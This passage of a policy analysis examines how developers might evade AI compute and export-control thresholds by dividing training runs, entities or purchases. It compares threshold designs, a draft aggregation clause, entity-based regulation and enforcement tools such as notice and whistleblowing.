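The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have extended licensing of AI chips to most of the world, with an allowance for small buyers. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, an exporter could send up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, per calendar year to any one "ultimate consignee", the company that finally receives the goods. This is a useful example of an aggregation rule because the limit applied to the year's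 total, regardless of the number of shipments.

A company that wanted 2.4 times the allowance could have divided the order among four separate consignees, each receiving 60 percent of the allowance. Four shipments to the same consignee would not have worked, because they would have counted together. A company could also have used one year's allowance in December and the next year's in January, as a bank customer can split a cash deposit across two days.

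BIS seems to have known about the problem with separate consignees. Wiley's alert *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* explains that exporters couldn't use the allowance for sales through distributors or for companies headquartered in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. Both conditions make it harder to hide the real buyer. Nobody knows how well the allowance would have worked, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026.

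A BIS rule published in the Federal Register in early 2026 sets a limit that is harder to avoid by splitting. It allows licensed exports of certain chips to China and Macau if total shipments of a product there are no more than 50 percent of its shipments to US customers. Dividing the chips among many Chinese buyers doesn't raise this limit. Selling one chip as two products wouldn't help a manufacturer either, because each product's limit would depend on its own US sales.

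Some buyers break the rules altogether. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, described underground markets in Shenzhen for small quantities of AI chips. Its researchers guessed that smugglers would bring a few hundred restricted chips into China in 2023, or possibly a few thousand.

Prosecutors have since found larger operations. In October 2025, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling. The US Justice Department said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips and had falsified the shipping papers. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that the defendants had used straw purchasers, who buy goods for somebody else while claiming to act for a customer who doesn't need a licence.

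These cases show that people will hide the real buyer when the chips are valuable enough. They are weaker evidence about splitting, because exporting the restricted chips to China without a license was illegal in any quantity. The closest equivalent under an AI law would be a developer that rents computing power through companies that appear unconnected to it.

### Renting the chips instead

For years, a Chinese company could use restricted chips without importing them. BIS didn't treat renting out computing power as an export, a position it reaffirmed in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Data centres in other countries could therefore buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers.

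Heim and Egan pointed out this gap in December 2023 but advised against closing it with a general ban. They reasoned that a cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses and cut off access at any time, while a seller loses control of a chip once it ships. They also noted that a few chips don't give a Chinese company an important new capability, but that it can combine chips from many small purchases.

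The November 2026 rule on remote access closed much of the gap. Its threshold is about 760 H100 chips' worth of computing. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also applies if a data centre starts renting that much computing to Chinese companies after it has received its chips. A company can't avoid the rule by putting American chips into foreign equipment either, because the rule doesn't exempt products with only a small share of American parts.

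The same rule requires licences for AI chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. BIS cited the risk that people would divert chips from these countries. It also made statements about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies, which Morrison Foerster considers open to dispute. The boundary between avoidance and evasion can therefore remain uncertain even after a government closes a gap.

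### What the chip cases suggest about reporting rules

Export controls give firms a stronger incentive to stay below a threshold than reporting rules do. Nvidia could lose its Chinese customers if its chips crossed the export limit, and those customers could lose access to equipment they badly wanted. An AI developer that crosses 10^26 operations in California can still train and sell its model, but faces more paperwork and scrutiny.

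The cost of compliance is also small compared with the cost of a large training run. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models. The example run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 67 million chip-hours at full speed, which would cost $134 million at $2 per chip-hour. If dividing the run wasted 1 percent of the computing, the developer would lose $1.3 million, about three times the €400,000 estimate.

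Yew and colleagues also cite an estimate that the Act could add up to 17 percent to development costs. For a $134 million run, that would be about $23 million, enough to make splitting attractive if it worked. But the cost of lawyers, tests and paperwork probably doesn't rise in proportion to compute, so the percentage is likely to be much lower for a very large model. Scrutiny could matter more to developers than paperwork, for example if an auditor's questions delayed a release.

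Developers also have more to lose from concealment than many chip buyers. A Chinese company that receives smuggled chips may be beyond the reach of American courts. But a large AI developer in California has offices, investors and a public reputation there, and many of its employees would probably know if it split a training run to deceive the regulator.

The chip cases therefore suggest only that, if crossing a compute threshold becomes a nuisance, developers may openly design models to fit just below it, as Nvidia did with its chips. A developer that had planned a model of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could use 10 percent less data and finish at 9.5 × 10^25. None of the state laws forbids this, and an aggregation rule can't prevent it, just as it doesn't prevent contract shifting.

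Secret splitting would become more likely if developers needed permission to train or release a model above the threshold. A developer could then lose a product, as chip companies and their customers can, and might accept much higher costs and legal risks to stay below the threshold.

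## Which threshold designs hold up when the work is divided?

No single threshold covers every way of dividing the work. A threshold on a model's cumulative compute works when a developer splits training among data centres, but it can miss work on other models and may leave no one responsible for reporting when independent firms train a model in turn. A threshold on a developer's total spending covers all of its models but not the work of separate companies. A law that uses both thresholds is harder to evade by splitting the work than a law that uses only one, because the two have different gaps.

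The table shows how five threshold designs perform when the example run of 2.4 × 10^26 operations is divided in three ways. In the first, one developer divides the run among four data centres. In the second, four legal entities each do a quarter of the training. In the third, one developer spreads the work over several models, for example by training a teacher and then a student.

| What the threshold counts | Four data centres | Four entities | Several models | Main cost |
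|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | Holds if the parts run together, doubtful if they run in turn | Doubtful | Fails | Disputes about where a run ends |
| A model's cumulative compute | Holds | Holds for contractors, mostly for partners, doubtful for independent firms | Depends on what else counts | Harder accounting |
| The size of a cluster | Depends on how low the limit is | Depends on who has to register | Holds | Many harmless owners have to register |
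| A customer's total use | Holds if cloud companies share data | Fails unless somebody links the accounts | Holds | Less privacy, more false alarms |
| A developer's total spending or revenue | Holds | Holds for affiliates only | Holds | Misses powerful models from smaller developers |

A threshold on single training runs is the weakest of the five designs. BIS's 2024 proposal had this weakness, since a developer could have divided training into four successive parts and called them four runs. The case for counting them separately is stronger if four companies each do one part, since each company starts its own job. Training a teacher model and training a student model distilled from it are two runs on any reading.

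A threshold that applies to each training run separately can still work if other controls back it up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) (2025), contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and it doesn't expressly add successive runs together. However, inspectors from the United States and China would have to approve every run above 10^22 FLOP in advance, so they would notice if someone kept asking to train the same model.

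Whether a cluster threshold holds depends on how long a cluster just below the limit would need to do the training:

time needed = operations in the run ÷ operations per second of the cluster

Executive Order 14110 set its limit at 10^20 operations per second. A single cluster just below that limit, running at full speed, could complete the example run in 28 days, so the developer could avoid the cluster report without splitting the run. Scher and colleagues set their limit at the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. One cluster of that size would need about 480 years to complete the run. Finishing in 100 days would take around 1,750 such clusters, all running at full speed. Splitting the run would still be possible in principle, but very hard to hide.

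Whether a cluster threshold holds up when ownership is divided depends on who has to report the cluster. The executive order put that duty on whoever acquired, developed or possessed the cluster, so four companies that each owned a quarter of the machines might have argued that none of them possessed one. The treaty applies to any set of chips in the same place, whoever owns them. Dividing the work among models makes no difference under either rule, because the owner has to register the cluster whatever it is used to train.

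A low limit also burdens small labs. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab. Under the treaty, a lab with slightly more than 16 would have to move its chips to a monitored facility, even if it only trained small models.

A customer threshold adds up everything on an account, so it includes both the teacher and the student. It also includes unrelated models, which is why Seferis and Fist's proposed method could produce many false alarms. A spending threshold likewise covers teacher models, synthetic data and failed experiments, whichever model they were for.

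No design holds up without qualification when the work is divided among four entities. Any law that measures computing or money also has to say which organisations count as one, and no measurement can settle that.

### An aggregation clause for training compute

The four questions from procurement law (intention or effect, period, identity and unity of purpose) are a good checklist for drafting a rule that adds up the parts of a model. In plain words, the rule might read:

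1. A model's training compute includes all computation that produced or changed its parameters, and all computation behind any earlier model it was built from. It doesn't matter where or when the computation took place, who did it, or why anyone divided it.
2. If that total exceeds a tenth of the threshold, the developer must add the computation it used to train any teacher model and to generate synthetic data for the model.
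3. Companies under common control, anyone working on their behalf, and anyone who has agreed with them to train the model together or in turn count as one developer.
4. An independent person who trains an existing model further is also its developer if the total exceeds the threshold and that person's own work makes up more than 1 percent of it. The person may rely on a reasonable estimate of the earlier computation.
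5. Computation doesn't count together merely because the same person paid for it or the same machines did it.

The clause is based on effect rather than intention, like the EU's ban on subdividing purchases, but it lacks that ban's exception for objective reasons. A shortage of electricity may be a good reason to train at four sites, but it doesn't make the model less capable.

The rule also has no fixed period, because parameters from three years ago are still part of the model. A developer therefore can't avoid it by spreading work over time, as a council can avoid a purchasing threshold by ordering furniture every five months. But developers have to keep records for as long as anyone builds on the model.

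Under the clause, the parts have unity of purpose if they contributed to the same parameters. This test is more concrete than whether several building works serve one economic and technical function. It doesn't work for teacher models and synthetic data, which shape a model without sharing its parameters, so the second rule counts them only if the developer did the work itself.

The first rule counts the four-part run as 2.4 × 10^26 operations, whether the developer uses one data centre or four and whether the parts run together or in turn. Using contractors or subsidiaries doesn't change the total. If four independent firms each do one part, the second firm's version has a total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Half of that is its own work, so it has to report. The third and fourth firms also have to report, but the first doesn't.

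Under the second rule, the teacher and student from the earlier example together count as 1.3 × 10^26 operations, including the teacher's work for the student. A student trained with 10^23 operations would stay outside the rule, because its training compute is far below a tenth of the threshold. The clause also leaves out four specialised models that a developer trains separately with 6 × 10^25 operations each, even if it sells them as one product. A spending threshold would cover that developer if it spent enough.

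Suppose four universities share a national computing centre, and each trains its own model from scratch. To make the test harder, suppose each model takes 3 × 10^25 operations, far more than a university would normally use. The centre does 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, and a single ministry pays for all of them. A rule that counts a customer's total use could flag the centre's account. The clause counts each model separately, so nobody has to report.

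The universities might instead all start from the same published model, trained by a company with 9.995 × 10^25 operations, and each add 10^23. Each resulting model is just above the threshold, at 1.0005 × 10^26 operations, but the university's own work is 0.1 percent of that total, so the fourth rule exempts it.

That exemption leaves a small gap. About 88 independent firms, each increasing the total by just under 1 percent, could take a model from 10^26 to 2.4 × 10^26 operations. The wording suggested earlier for the EU closes this gap by adding the firms' modifications together, but it could put all the duties on a firm whose own change was tiny. The version here seems better for small firms, since 88 firms are very unlikely to do this without an agreement.

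Both percentages are only illustrations, and applying the clause would take more work than counting the final run's compute. Casper and colleagues suggest one more exception, for work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Without this exception, a developer close to the threshold would have a reason to skip such work. They admit that companies may pass off ordinary improvements as safety work, so they would require a justification that auditors can check.

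### Regulating the developer instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) proposes that laws cover large AI developers instead of particular models. Its sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only an example.

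One argument for regulating AI companies, rather than only individual models, compares them to banks. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a new drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become risky overnight if something goes wrong inside the bank, so many of the rules apply to the bank itself. Some risks at AI companies, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee, also have little to do with any one model.

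The proposal also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. A covered company might have to report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in its models, and report major decisions in between. These duties would apply whether the company called its latest product a new model, an update or a combination of old ones. This is the proposal's greatest strength against splitting, because most of the methods in the previous sections work by keeping something out of one model's total.

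Ball and Ramakrishnan recognise that a company could divide itself to stay below a spending threshold. A developer that spends $2.4 billion a year, for example, could set up four subsidiaries that each spend $600 million, so that none reaches the $1 billion threshold. They reply that American law already has ways to handle this. Courts can sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners, which lawyers call piercing the veil. Labour law can treat closely integrated businesses as one employer, and banking rules have tests for common control. They add that only five to ten American firms develop frontier AI, so a bad-faith attempt to evade the law would be particularly obvious.

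This is a good reply for subsidiaries, though the sample wording should state that affiliates count together, as the state laws do for revenue. It's weaker for spin-offs and for independent firms that take turns training a model, because there may be no common control and no sham for a court to disregard. A rule on agreements between companies, like the third rule in the clause above, would help with these cases too.

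A company can also divide its spending between calendar years. If it spends $900 million every year, it never crosses the annual threshold, although it spends $1.8 billion over two years. A drafter could use a two-year total, but then the law would cover some companies that had one unusually expensive year.

The larger drawback of a high spending threshold is that it misses smaller developers. At $2 per chip-hour and full speed, the example run costs about $134 million. A company could train that model, spend another $500 million on research and still be well below a $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to that problem.

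They also discuss a mixed design, in which training one model above 10^26 operations triggers duties that cover everything the company does. They consider this a sensible intermediate step. It would cover the $634 million company, but a developer could avoid it by keeping every model below the threshold. If a law applied to any company that met either the compute test or the spending test, a developer would have to limit both the compute used to train each model and its total spending to avoid it.

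### Two measures instead of one

Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that crossing either one is enough. Developers can trade one for the other to some extent. For example, paying people to write text costs more than generating it with a model, but avoids the large amount of computing that generation takes. Each measure can also make up for errors in the other. A developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know how much computing they took, but its invoice shows what it paid.

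California's vetoed SB 1047 also used both measures, but it covered a newly trained model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million (Pistillo and Villalobos). Ball and Ramakrishnan say the legislature added the cost test because computing gets cheaper, so a fixed number of operations would gradually cover more and more ordinary models. That concern is fair, but requiring both makes the law easier to avoid. If the price of a chip-hour fell from $2 to $1.40, the example run would cost $94 million, and the developer could train the model in one piece without being covered.

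An "either" rule covers more companies, including some with expensive data and a fairly weak model. A legislature that is mainly worried about splitting should probably accept this and set the cost threshold high.

MIRI's treaty proposal shows how a second measure can help with clusters. The original text already covered chips that "are networked to perform workloads together", even if they were far apart, so it prohibited secret training on many small clusters. But an inspector who found one small cluster could not easily tell that it belonged to a network, and its owner could deny it.

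MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore adds a memory limit. The original definition covered clusters whose "computing capacity" exceeded that of 16 H100 chips. The new one adds "or accelerator memory", so it also covers clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Memory matters because it limits how large a model each site can easily train, and chips of similar speed can have very different amounts of it.

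MIRI estimates that this change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from a simulator that extends the results of published experiments to much larger models than anyone had trained this way. Cost and the number of sites probably do rise, because an evader has to stay below both limits. The limit does not stop a developer from dividing a run among large, registered data centres, so inspectors still have to find out what the chips there are doing.

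### Designation below the threshold

The EU has a different safeguard for models that stay below the compute threshold. The European Commission can designate such a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Designation doesn't depend on how the developer divided the work, so it is useful against evasion methods that the law's drafters didn't anticipate.

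When the duties begin depends on whether the developer crossed the threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer whose model really is below 10^25 FLOP has to comply from the moment it learns of the decision, so it loses the benefit of any gap in the rule it had used. If the developer crossed the threshold and failed to notify the Commission, the duties began when it crossed, and the Commission may fine it.

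Designation only works if the Commission notices the model, which may happen after millions of people have started using it. Designation also doesn't settle who is responsible. In the earlier example, two firms trained a model with 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, and apparently neither had to notify anyone. The Commission could classify that model as systemic-risk, but the duties fall on a provider, and it would still have to explain why the second firm counts as a provider despite the Commission's own one-third test.

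This flexibility creates uncertainty for honest developers, who can calculate their compute before training but can't know how their model will compare with the best ones on the market a year later. Under the guidelines, this standard will move as the best models improve. After a designation, a developer has to wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and it needs new reasons.

An early draft of SB 1047 tried to do something similar without a case-by-case decision. As Pistillo and Villalobos describe it, the draft covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This test, which the final bill dropped, would have accounted for better algorithms automatically, but each developer would have had to guess how well its model would perform.

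### Notice, whistleblowers and an offence of structuring

A regulator can add up the parts more easily if the developer has to describe the whole plan first. The Commission's guidelines tell providers to estimate a model's cumulative compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, even though training isn't finished. If it is below, the provider must keep checking.

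Suppose a developer plans four parts of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in total. If it has already booked the computing for all four, it can't credibly claim that it foresaw only the first. An investigator can also compare the booking with the estimate, much as a budget can show that a buyer planned four orders as one purchase.

The treaty requires much more. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors would get supervised access to all the training code and data as well as the estimate. This would make it hard to hide the connection between two runs, but it would also show inspectors some of a company's most valuable secrets. That would be a lot to ask under a rule that only requires developers to publish a report.

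Computing records don't show whether two firms secretly agreed to train a model in turn, so the best evidence may come from an employee who knew. Scher and colleagues would give whistleblowers protection, rewards and confidential ways to report. MIRI argues that a hidden network of tens of thousands of small sites would need so many technicians that nobody could rely on all of them to stay silent. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, also recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting. A run divided among four large data centres would involve fewer people than MIRI's network, but many of the developer's own engineers would have to know about it.

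Finally, lawmakers could make compute structuring an offence in itself, as Congress did with cash. The treaty draft has a version of this for hardware, under which governments may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to evade the duty to register clusters, or to cause a set of chips to fall outside the definition. The first prohibition depends on purpose, while the second seems to depend mainly on the result.

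For training compute, the offence might cover anyone who divides training among places, companies or models, or hides a connection between them, to avoid a reporting duty. It could apply to the 88 firms in the chain above, or to the four specialised models, if somebody had arranged them for that purpose. It would also cover contractors and cloud companies that knowingly helped.

An offence of dividing work to avoid the reporting threshold shouldn't apply to a developer that trains less to stay below it, since its model should then be slightly less capable. Even with that exception, the offence would worry honest developers. Engineers choose between one site and four for many reasons, and a single email that mentions the threshold could make an ordinary decision look suspicious. The aggregation clause and a fine for failing to comply are probably enough to enforce a duty to publish a report.

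The case for an offence is stronger if developers need permission to release a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a US Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If such a law used a compute threshold, a developer could gain much more from staying below it than it can under the state laws.

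### Critics of compute thresholds

A lower threshold is harder to avoid by splitting. The developer must split the example run into at least 24 parts to bring each down to 10^25 operations, but into only three for 10^26. The lower threshold also covers many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will be above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either handle many models or keep raising the threshold.

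This is already a political dispute in the United States. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a draft bill with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, saying it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. But according to Kaplan's figures for Anthropic, most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world, took less than 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^26 or higher would miss them. A revenue test could spare start-ups without raising the threshold for everyone.

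Other critics would stop using compute as the main trigger. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI, and more pre-training reliably produced a better model. Reasoning training and distillation have weakened that link. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) ties the advantages of compute rules to a period when companies improved their models mainly by making them larger. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argues that a threshold encourages companies to get their models below it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous".

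Ball and Ramakrishnan add that no definition of training compute will work for long, because training methods keep changing. They ask, for example, whether a developer should count computation twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier saved copy. The clause above would exclude the work done between that copy and the failure, since it didn't produce the final parameters. Casper and colleagues would include it, because a developer could otherwise label useful work as a failure. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask about models that keep learning after release. The clause counts that learning, so a model released at 9 × 10^25 operations could cross the threshold months later without a new training run.

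States may answer these questions differently, and every answer creates a new boundary for companies to plan around. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to respond with expensive audits that do little for safety. This is the best argument against relying on ever more detailed counting rules.

The alternatives also have problems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 partly over whether to regulate by cost and computation or by a system's actual risks. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. Ball and Ramakrishnan are wary of capability triggers because, if finding a dangerous ability brought a company under the law, the company would have a reason not to look for one.

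The main remaining alternative is a spending threshold, which Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer. It removes the need to count operations, but regulators would have to decide which salaries, chips and data purchases count as advanced AI research, and a company could have some of that work done by a firm it doesn't control. Accountants and courts have much more experience with such questions than with training compute. A spending threshold is therefore probably the better main trigger for the largest developers. A cumulative compute threshold is still useful for covering a smaller company that trains one very large model.
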